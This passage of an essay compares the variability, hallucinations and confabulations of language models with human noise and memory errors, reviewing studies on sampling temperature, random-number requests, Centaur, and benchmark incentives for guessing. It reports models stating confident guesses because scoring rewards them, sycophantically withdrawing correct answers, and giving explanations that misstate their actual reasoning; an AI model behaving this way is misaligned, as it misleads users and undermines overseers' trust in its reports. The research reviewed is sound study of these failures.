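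Zhu and Griffiths conjecture that learning to predict the next word leads a model to make a similar kind of inference. But their derivation concerns the model's most probable answer, so even if it is right, it explains the average answers and not how much they vary. The human data also have a rival explanation, in which the mind sometimes misreads a sample, counting a rainy day as dry or the reverse, and nothing else pulls the answer towards the middle. If the mind misreads one sample in twelve, the average answer is $\frac{11}{12}\theta + \frac{1}{12}(1-\theta)$, which gives exactly the means in the table. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that the models' answers do not show which theory is correct.

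### A ceiling on the variance

Both patterns can also easily arise without either mechanism. A respondent who answered 0.5 to every question would score 0 on the balanced identities, 0.5 on those with one extra plus term and 1 on those with two. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge this but reply that people and models rarely give one fixed answer. However, a preference for middling numbers would also produce both patterns. A respondent who always answered halfway between a coherent probability and 0.5 would score 0, 0.25 and 0.5, so the deviation with two extra terms would again be twice the deviation with one.

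The upside-down U is weaker evidence still, because of some simple arithmetic. For any number $x$ between 0 and 1, $x^2$ is no larger than $x$. The average of $x^2$ therefore can't exceed the mean, $m$. Since the variance is the average of $x^2$ minus $m^2$,

$$\text{variance} \le m - m^2 = m(1-m)$$

This ceiling is 0.25 at a mean of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.1 and about 0.01 at 0.01, so its plot against the mean is itself an upside-down U. Answers that average 0.01 must nearly all lie close to 0, whether they come from a person, a language model or a random process.

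A respondent's curve can stay below the ceiling without taking that shape. For example, a variance of 0.001 at every mean from 0.01 to 0.99 would produce a flat line. But answers that scatter widely in the middle of the scale have to scatter less at the ends, so a great many processes will produce the shape. Comparing how high the curves rise and where they reach zero would be more informative. In the worked example, the curve peaks at about a fourteenth of the ceiling and reaches zero at a mean of 0.083, not at 0. Zhu and Griffiths found that larger models gave lower curves.

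### How widely the answers spread

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the amount of variation directly in *COGGYM*, which tested 50 models on 258 published experiments on everyday reasoning, with questions such as how much blame a person deserves for a bad outcome. At a temperature of 1, repeated answers from GPT-5.2 had 72 percent of the variability found among the human participants. The figure was 38 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 percent for Gemma 4 and 10 percent for Claude Opus. Because models differed sevenfold at the same temperature, a single figure for language models in general would make little sense.

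A model can predict people's average answers relatively well without matching how much their answers vary. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best fit to people's average answers on the text experiments, with an $R^2$ of 0.59, but its answers had well under half the human variability. A perfect fit would be 1, and comparing the human data with themselves gives 0.93.

The distribution of model answers can also have the wrong shape. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, repeated nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order, with models in place of people. The models usually reproduced the effect that each experiment was designed to find, but often not the width, extreme answers or separate peaks of the human distribution.

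*Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes an example from earlier research, a game in which people's choices vary more than models' do. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 points and receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 19 is therefore a good reply to 20, 18 is a good reply to 19, and so on. People's choices ranged widely, with a median of 17, presumably because people differ in how many steps they think ahead and how many they expect of the other player. The models almost always chose 19 or 20.

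A model's answers can also vary little on questions where people's answers vary a lot. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), respondents could call a man and a woman equally likely to hold a certain job, or give an answer that treated the two differently. For each of three jobs, between 36 and 42 percent of people treated the two differently. Claude did so in 61 percent of runs for firefighters, 1 percent for construction workers and none for butchers. GPT-4o did so most often for construction workers, at 44 percent, and never for firefighters. If Claude's answers were pooled across the three jobs, they would include a substantial share of both kinds, even though its answers for two of the jobs barely varied.

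### What a higher temperature adds

If the answers are too uniform, raising the temperature might help. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) tested this in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* with word associations, in which a person reads a word and says what comes to mind. They had answers from 100 people to each of 490 words, and prompted three fairly small open models 100 times with each word.

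Variability is the number of different first answers per word. Typicality is how popular an answer is among people, measured in standard deviations above the average for human answers to that word.

| Respondent | Different answers, temperature 1 | Different answers, temperature 2 | Typicality, temperature 1 | Typicality, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.5 | 33.8 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
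| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 27.5 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.56 | 2.47 |

The 100 people gave an average of 38.4 different answers per word, with a typicality of 1.67. At a temperature of 2, Mistral came close to the human number of answers, but its typicality fell far below the human level, so much of the added variety consisted of words that few people would say. Qwen's answers varied too little. For "beach", 47 percent of people said "sand" and the group gave 30 different answers, while Qwen at a temperature of 1 said "sand" all 100 times. Even at a temperature of 2, it rarely gave anything but the most popular answers. No model matched people on both measures at any setting.

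Temperature never changes the order of the scores, so a model that ranks a rare reply above a common one will do so at every temperature. A token that is far ahead, as "Paris" was, also keeps a large lead.

*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026) reports an extreme case of low variation in a model's answers. People and Llama 3.3 70B read sentences containing "even" or "only" and rated the ability of the person described from 1 to 5. For the "only" sentences, people's ratings averaged 4.31, while the model answered 5 in all 20 runs of each prompt at a temperature of 1. In a follow-up on some of the sentences, the model's answers stayed highly stable at every temperature from 0 to 2.

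In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) asked participants to judge whether someone had broken a rule, for example when a blind man brings his guide dog into a restaurant that forbids dogs. They tried ten temperatures for each model and kept the one at which the spread of its answers came closest to people's. The models' standard deviations were still between 0.57 and 0.70, compared with 1.16 for people. The gap was not statistically significant for Gemini Pro and Llama 3, so the tuning may have helped them more than it helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.

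Zhang and colleagues had more success in their business experiments. Adjusting the temperature together with the rules that exclude unlikely tokens often brought the models' answers closer to the human distribution. In some cases, an open model with adjusted settings matched or beat a proprietary model on default settings. But researchers can only tell which setting is best if they already have the human answers.

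### One respondent, asked many times

Most of these comparisons, like the one about the height of a building, are between many people and a single respondent. Brousse and Radpour object to this too, but their objection also applies when a model's answers vary less than a crowd's, because they may still vary as much as one person's. In the sentencing example, occasion noise made up a sixth of the variance, so the standard deviation of one judge's sentences in one case would be about 41 percent of the court's. If real people were like those invented judges, Gemini's 38 percent would be close to the variability of a single person, and GPT-5.2's 72 percent would be well above it.

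To make repeated answers more like those of a crowd, researchers often give the model a description of a different person each time. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents this way, each from the profile of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared their answers to 15 attitude questions with the participants' own. The profiles affected the synthetic answers much more than the real ones. They accounted for 19 percent of the variance in the real participants' answers, while the variance they produced in the synthetic answers was equal to 62 percent of that human variance for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47 percent for GPT-5-mini.

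Two women of the same age, country and declared values will still disagree about many things, and each may answer differently next week. Suchecki and Florès tested whether rerunning the model on the same profile would reproduce this variation, and found that it reproduced only 12 percent. The model's answers were therefore a poor guide to what each person would say, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.26 between a synthetic respondent and the person it was based on.

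The natural way to compare noise within one mind is to ask one person the same question twice and do the same with one model. Models do change their answers. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three questionnaire items twice in identical wording, and the two answers matched exactly in 70.5 percent of the pairs. The other 29.5 percent can't be compared directly with the 25 percent of choices that people reverse between similar gambles, because the rate of disagreement depends heavily on the questions and answer options, and both differ here.

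Even with identical questions, retesting a person would differ from rerunning a model. According to *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), a human retest also picks up changes in occasion and state, such as tiredness, while rerunning a model repeats only the random draw.

Human retests also set a limit on how well any prediction could do. Anthis and colleagues describe a project that gave models interview transcripts from 1,052 people and had them predict each person's survey answers. The predictions were 85 percent as accurate as predictions based on the person's own answers from two weeks earlier. That is impressive, but the models were reproducing the stable part of people's answers, not the noise that kept people from perfectly matching their own earlier answers.

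### What carries over from one answer to the next

When people tap out one second over and over, their errors drift. Separate runs of a model, however, each start from the same text and weights, and nothing carries over from the previous run. As long as the provider doesn't change the service between runs, the answers will show no drift or 1/f noise, however widely they vary. The five repeats in Zhu and Griffiths's experiment were separate runs of this kind.

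When a model gives many answers in one text, each answer becomes part of the input for the next. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, compared this with separate runs by having Llama 3.1 8B produce random whole numbers from 0 to 99. When the model produced one number per run, some numbers came up far too often. When it produced many numbers in one text, the overall distribution improved, but the numbers were correlated with earlier ones.

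An experimenter can therefore control whether the answers are autocorrelated by choosing how to collect them. To test whether a model drifts as people do, the experimenter would have to collect the answers from one continuous text. Even then the comparison would be uneven, because the model's input contains every earlier answer word for word, as if the person tapping had a printed list of every previous tap.

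### Random numbers on request

Requests for random numbers make a good test because researchers can compare a model's answers with both true randomness and a long record of how people fall short of it. People who make up coin flips start with heads too often, switch between heads and tails too often and avoid long runs.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, found the same tendencies in language models, often stronger than in people. About 80 percent of people start with heads. For a single flip at a temperature of 1, the models' share ranged from 81 percent for Qwen to 100 percent for Llama 3, with GPT-4 at 89 percent. A fair coin switches sides half the time and people switch about 60 percent of the time, but most of the models averaged about 70 percent, or around five of the seven possible switches in eight flips. Raising the temperature weakened these patterns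 but didn't remove them.

So far the models look like people with stronger biases, but the resemblance is weaker when the wording changes. When the instructions mention heads before tails, 87 percent of people start with heads, compared with 67 percent when the instructions mention tails first. Qwen showed the opposite effect in a test at a temperature of 1.5, starting with heads in 47 percent of sequences when the prompt named heads first and 91 percent when it named tails first. GPT-3.5 shifted in the same direction as people, and Llama 3.1 hardly changed.

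Llama 3 switched between heads and tails 65 percent of the time with spaces between the letters, but only 38 percent of the time without them. A fair coin would switch 50 percent of the time. Removing the spaces would probably not reverse people's bias in this way. Van Koevering and Kleinberg concluded that neither memorised sequences nor the division of text into tokens was enough to explain the excessive switching.

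An older experiment, reported in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance* (Harrison, 2024), compared 10,000 sequences of "random" digits from GPT-3.5 with published results from 37 people. The model exaggerated one human bias and reversed another.

| Next digit | Truly random | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 10% | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| One higher | 9% | 15.4% | 6.3% |
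| One lower | 9% | 16.9% | 7.8% |

When asked for random digits, people repeat a digit slightly less often than chance would, and GPT-3.5 almost never repeated one. People also count up or down too often, but the model did so less often than chance. If the model had the same biases as people, only stronger, it would have counted more than they do.

The contrast is sharpest when models are asked for a single number. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) made 75,600 such requests to six models, in seven languages and at six temperatures, and often got nearly the same number every time. One of the models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers. In about 30 percent of cases this reasoning included the idea of using personal details, such as the model's birthday or telephone number, and in some calls it covered as many as 40 candidate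 numbers. Its final answers were still fairly predictable.

A crowd of people also has favourite numbers, so a model that has learned which ones are popular may pick a favourite in each run. One person asked a hundred times would behave differently. After saying 42, they would probably choose something else next, which a model can't do across separate runs because each run has no record of the others.

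### Asking for the spread directly

Researchers can get human-like variation from a model without sampling its answers. Wu and colleagues told each model to estimate how a group of people would answer, instead of answering as a participant, and to give a probability for each possible response. They measured the distance between this estimate and the real human distribution, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match.

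On the text experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro's median distance from the human distribution was 0.29 when the researchers built the model's distribution from ten separate runs, and 0.11 when they asked the model for the distribution directly. For comparison, two halves of the human sample differ by about 0.05, and spreading the answers evenly over all the options, without reading the question, gives an average distance of 0.28. Ten runs of a strong model were thus about as far from the human distribution as an even spread. The model's answers clustered too tightly, even though their average was often roughly right.

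Gemini can evidently describe human variation much better than its own repeated answers reproduce it. But a description of variation is a single answer, which greedy decoding could produce without any random draw. A program could then sample from the list, as Turing's digital computer did with values of pi. This would simulate people only in the first of the three senses, by matching the statistics of a group.

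Researchers can also directly read the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible answer. Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi (2024), in *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs*, did this with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 for a game in which players choose a word to pick out one of three objects, or work out which object a word refers to. The models' probabilities varied from one set of objects to another in ways that people's choices did not. Averaged over many sets, the probabilities could fit the human proportions well, but only with some methods of averaging, so a good fit partly reflects the researchers' choice of method.

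### Training on human choices

The most ambitious attempt to build a human-like respondent is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They trained Llama 3.1 70B further on the results of psychology experiments. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critical comment, puts the training data at more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and grants that Centaur predicted human choices in each task better than the model specialised for it.

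A model can predict a person's choices well and still simulate them badly, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Suppose a person playing two slot machines chooses the left one for 55 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying, and chooses the right one for the next 45. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be wrong only once. It predicts well because it keeps receiving the person's real choices, including the switch to the right machine. But if the rule is used to generate the choices, it will repeat the first one forever.

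Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur both ways in a game like this one, with a switch after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted the choices of a standard learning model better than the ordinary Llama did, but when it played the game itself, it adapted to the switch less well than Llama. Some runs kept choosing the same machine after it had stopped being the better one, and others chose each machine about half the time, as if at random. The runs differed from one another, but not in the way people differ when they learn from rewards.

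In a second game, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they have more chances to use what they learn. Centaur did not show this effect when it played the game itself, although its training had included the task. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training, Centaur made many more errors than people, both by continuing to apply old rules and by failing to keep applying current ones.

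Further training on human choices also did not guarantee a better fit to new experiments. On the text experiments of Wu and colleagues, Centaur's fit to people's average answers was 0.42, against 0.48 for the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because that Llama had been through training to follow instructions, and Centaur started from a version that had not.)

*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more positive. It describes recent versions of Centaur as producing data that are often hard to distinguish from human behaviour, and proposes using such models to try out experiments, with regular checks against new human data. These versions may do better than the one Namazova and colleagues tested.

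Some of the criticism would stand even if they did. *Not Even Wrong* calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching outputs alone cannot show whether a system thinks. Both objections concern the third sense of "simulate", a shared process. Namazova and colleagues don't require a shared process. They compare a simulated participant to AlphaFold, a program that is valuable because it predicts the shapes of proteins, although it does not model how they fold. Centaur meets the first sense of "simulate" when it has a real person's earlier choices to work from, but in their tests it stopped doing so when it had only its own earlier choices.

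## Hallucination and confabulation in models and in people

The argument's third premise is that a model's falsehoods are like human errors. To judge this, we need to know where the falsehoods come from. In the paper with the three wrong birthdays, Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training produces falsehoods and the second fails to remove them. In the first stage, *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. In the second, *post-training*, developers turn the resulting *base model* into an assistant, partly by rewarding some answers over others.

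### Why true text still produces errors

Models repeat some of the falsehoods in their training text, but Kalai and colleagues show that a base model should make errors even if every training document is true.

They compare two tasks. One is to produce valid text. The other is to classify text as valid or invalid, when half the examples come from the training documents and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the second task after a fashion, because it assigns a probability to every piece of text. If there are $|E|$ possible errors, the classifier accepts whatever has a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejects everything else. When this classifier does badly, the model must produce many errors:

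$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid texts, and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration.

The classifier can fail by accepting an error or by rejecting valid texts. It accepts an error only if the model gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model will produce it at least that often. The valid texts it rejects can together hold at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's probability. If they make up much of the training text, most of the probability they should have had must have gone to errors, unless $\delta$ is large.

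One example is a question about the birthday of someone who never appears in the training text. One date is right and 364 are wrong. With no information about the person, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It misclassifies every valid example and none of the errors, so its misclassification rate is one half. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent. A model that draws a date from those probabilities is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7 percent.

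A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast. The $\delta$ in the formula measures a weaker form of calibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Pretraining tends to close this gap, because while it exists, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions.

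A program can avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by answering only the questions on a fixed list and declining the rest. But such a program would be bad at predicting text. Kalai and colleagues therefore think hallucinations are inevitable only in base models, which are trained to predict text.

### Facts that appear only once

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

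The number of facts that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how many never appear, a method that Kalai and colleagues credit to Turing. Suppose the text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. If the text grew, about one new mention in five would probably be of someone whose birthday had not appeared before. A base model fitted to the original text will state birthdays for such people about as often as people do, and nearly all the dates will be wrong. It may still give the correct dates for the 200 people whose birthdays appear once.

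The exact theorem gives a lower bound of 20 percent minus a few terms. The largest of these is often $(35 + 6 \ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. It is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion, so the bound is weak for small collections. For large ones, the bound can't be raised much, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated method whose error rate barely exceeds it.

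Some errors have other causes. Early language models predicted each word from the previous two, so the word "She" couldn't affect whether they continued "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". If the sentence begins with "He" half the time, such a model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it learns from. The wrong counts of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" may have a similar cause, since models receive the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than separate letters. When DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word in its reasoning, it correctly counted one D.

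The theory applies to any system whose training rewards it for matching the distribution of text, whatever kind of neural network it uses and whether or not it predicts one word at a time. A person who has never heard a cousin's birthday has the same gap in their knowledge, but nothing trains people to state dates as often as obituaries state them.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could remove many of these errors by teaching models to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing "10 September" for an unknown birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so it scores about 0.003 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

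They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | $t=0.5$ (penalty 1) | $t=0.75$ (penalty 3) | $t=0.9$ (penalty 9) |
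|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper gives the penalty at $t=0.75$ as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

A model with a 60 percent chance of being right should answer under the first two rules and decline under the other two, even though its knowledge is the same in all four cases.

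In a post that accompanies the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 46% | 24% |

If only right answers count, the older o4-mini scores two points higher than the newer model. If each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 and the newer model scores −4. The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading. But it does show that two models can get about the same number of questions right while one makes nearly three times as many errors as the other.

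### How much models guess now

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark that penalises guessing, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. The *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Only four of 40 models had a positive net score when the benchmark came out, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

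Models have become more accurate since then, but not always more likely to decline to answer. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 answered 7 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50 percent.

A September report from Artificial Analysis (2026) shows a similar trade. Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2 percent of the questions right, up from 65.4 percent for Fable 5, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6 to 72.6 percent. These figures imply that wrong answers rose from about 22.0 to 23.8 percent of all questions. Right and wrong answers therefore rose by the same amount, and the net score didn't change. The result is the same as if Fable 5.1 had attempted another 3.6 percent of the questions and got half of them right.

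Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the benchmark, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. It lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, with 79 percent right and a net score of 67. That implies it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, more than half of those it didn't get right. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8 percent.

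A small model can do well on this measure because declining to answer takes little knowledge. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know", whereas one that has learned some must estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

These differences suggest that the rate of guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model. Developers may now have more reason to reduce it, since Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the hallucination rate a 5 percent weight in the company's overall index, alongside 10 percent for accuracy on the same questions. People can also decide to guess less, but this doesn't remove the noise from the judgements they still make.

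### False answers without a random draw

A model can make the same guess on every run. If it gives every date nearly the same probability, greedy decoding will always produce the slightly more probable date, which is just as likely to be wrong as one drawn at random.

Simhi and colleagues found that greedy decoding could produce false answers even when the model had the right answer stored. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, using factual questions that two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had answered wrongly. They tried to elicit the right answers without adding hints by rewording each question, varying the instructions, and using five decoding settings, one of them greedy.

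With ten rewordings and instructions that asked only for an answer, the model got 36 percent of the questions wrong under every condition and never expressed doubt. It answered another 62 percent correctly under at least one condition. It never got the remaining 2 percent right, but expressed uncertainty at least once. Across different decoding settings, Llama's responses were identical only 34 percent of the time, but questions fell into the same one of these three groups 85 percent of the time.

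The 36 percent is an upper limit, because an eleventh rewording might produce a right answer. The 62 percent may include some lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random on a yes-or-no question would get at least one right answer in ten attempts more than 99.9 percent of the time. Luck is less likely on most factual questions, which have many more possible answers, but a right answer under one condition can still be a guess rather than a recovered fact.

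When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of questions with persistent errors and no expressed doubt fell from 36 to 4 percent, and the share with expressed uncertainty rose from 2 to 32 percent. A single expression of doubt was enough to move a question from one group to the other, so these figures don't show that the models became reliably candid. But they do suggest that many of the persistent errors were guesses the models made because the instructions asked for an answer.

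### A familiar name and a missing fact

Researchers at Anthropic found a mechanism that helps explain when a model guesses. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. The paper breaks the model's internal activity into *features*, patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept, and traces how these features affect one another.

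Haiku declined to answer by default. When a user asked a question, features associated with being unable to answer became active. If the question contained a familiar name, "known entity" features suppressed those features, and the model answered. Haiku answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan played, but said it did not know when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the "known entity" features in the question about Batkin, Haiku said that he played chess.

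The same failure can happen without any interference. A name may be familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model has not learned the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined to answer when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando and colleagues, 2025) describes similar features in Google's small Gemma models. Amplifying them could make a model refuse questions about familiar people or invent details about unfamiliar ones. The features were already present in the base model, which suggests that post-training used an existing familiarity signal.

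In this mechanism, the model gives a false answer only when it lacks a fact and a signal wrongly allows it to answer. Neither condition involves a random draw. The mechanism isn't a general theory of hallucination, though, because it mainly concerns questions about named people and things, and the researchers could trace only some of what happens inside the model.

### Confabulation after brain damage

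In his 1987 paper *Two Types of Confabulation*, the neuropsychiatrist Michael Kopelman distinguished two kinds of confabulation. *Provoked* confabulation is a false answer to a question that tests a weak memory. *Spontaneous* confabulation occurs without such a question, and Kopelman suggested that it may require damage to the frontal lobes as well as memory loss.

Kopelman asked healthy people and patients with Alzheimer's disease or Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, to recall a short story. After a long delay, the healthy people made errors like those the patients made much sooner. He concluded that provoked confabulation is a normal response to a weak memory. This gives some support to the view that everyone confabulates.

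Model errors most resemble provoked confabulation, since they usually come in reply to a question. Spontaneous confabulation can be quite different. The neurologist Armin Schnider described a patient who insisted on leaving the hospital to feed her baby, although her child was over 30. Her belief came from a real period of her life, and she tried to act on it. DeepSeek's answer of 3 July had no comparable origin.

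Filling a gap is also only part of the clinical explanation for confabulation. Many people with severe amnesia don't confabulate but instead say they can't remember. A common view is that confabulation also requires a failure of monitoring, so the person doesn't reject a false memory as they normally would. Similarly, Haiku gave a false answer when it lacked a fact and its default refusal was suppressed. But the similarity is between two very general descriptions, and it doesn't show that the mechanisms have anything more in common.

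Patients who act on their false memories presumably believe them. A model's confident tone is much weaker evidence of belief, since DeepSeek gave three different birthdays for the same person with equal confidence. The probabilities a model assigns to its answers can be more informative. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right before post-training, and matched less well afterwards. So a model can state an answer without expressing doubt even when its probabilities indicate considerable uncertainty.

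People who confabulate spontaneously often hold on to their story when someone contradicts it, or replace it with another. Chatbots tend to give way too easily. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that chatbots often withdrew correct answers when a user just asked whether they were sure. Kim and colleagues found that many wrong answers also change when the question is reworded. Neither kind of change means that the model has checked the fact.

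Self-monitoring is harder to compare. Kim and colleagues tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting false answers. Among the methods that estimate uncertainty, those that read the model's internal activity were best at detecting the persistent errors, and those that relied on the answer's wording were worst. Some models may therefore contain a usable signal of error that doesn't appear in their answers. In a patient with damaged monitoring, that signal may be missing or unreliable. Such a model might be more like a student who knowingly bluffs in an exam than like the patient.

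### False explanations of one's own reasoning

Healthy people also give false accounts of why they did something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the far-right pair much more often than the far-left one. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and when the experimenters suggested that position might have mattered, nearly all denied it.

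In a later experiment, reported in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), people chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and many explained their "choice" by citing features that only the rejected face had.

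Models do something that looks very similar. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used one set of features to estimate the sum and another to work out that it must end in 5. When asked how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when A was wrong, and wrote reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern.

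Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often have no access to the real reason for their behaviour, so they explain it with a theory of what a sensible reason would be. A model that learned from people's explanations could easily produce the same sort of theory. This is probably the best argument for using "confabulation" for both people and models, since each gives a plausible reason in place of the actual cause. It is a poor argument for comparing hallucination with noise, however, because the shoppers' explanations were wrong in much the same way, and Haiku's description of carrying the 1 is wrong whether or not its wording changes from run to run.

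### The dispute over the word

Hinton prefers to call language model errors "confabulation" rather than "hallucination" because he thinks they arise in the same way as people's false memories. People reconstruct the past from what they have learned instead of replaying a stored recording, and the same process produces both accurate and false memories. Hinton's example is John Dean, a former White House lawyer who testified about the Watergate scandal. Recordings later showed that Dean got many details of conversations wrong, although he was truthful about the cover-up as a whole. A language model also reconstructs its answers instead of looking them up.

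But Dean had taken part in the conversations, and his errors distorted real events. Marcus, who objects that the underlying processes differ, often cites a model's false claim that he has a pet chicken called Henrietta. The model had no memory of such a chicken to distort. Hinton's comparison works better for facts that a model has partly learned than for facts that were never in its training text. Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts errors most directly for facts of the second kind.

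Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is Bullshit*, reject both words in favor of "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for the truth. Like von Csefalvay, they object that "hallucination" implies misperception. They add that "confabulation" suggests that a system that normally tries to tell the truth has gone wrong, whereas they think the model does the same thing whether its statement is true or false. They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also involves an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind and more tentative about the hard kind.

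Tests that give a lucky guess the same score as a known fact support part of this view. But complete indifference to truth doesn't describe Haiku very well, because its answers depended on a signal that roughly tracked whether it had learned about the person it was asked about. The signal can be wrong, but it makes true answers more likely and false ones less likely.

Even researchers who accept the term "confabulation" use it for different things. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) apply it to false answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In one of their examples, a model is asked which protein a cancer drug targets, and it sometimes names the right variant and sometimes a wrong one.

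They detect such answers by asking a question several times and grouping the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. They then calculate the *semantic entropy*:

$$H = -\sum_c P(c)\ln P(c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of meaning $c$. When ten answers all have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If they divide five, three and two among three meanings, it is 1.03, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer scored higher than a right one about 79 percent of the time on average, compared with about 69 percent for a version that ignored meaning. (Random scores would give 50 percent.)

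Semantic entropy measures noise without reference to the truth. A model that always gives the same birthday scores 0, whether that birthday is right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that it detects consistent errors.

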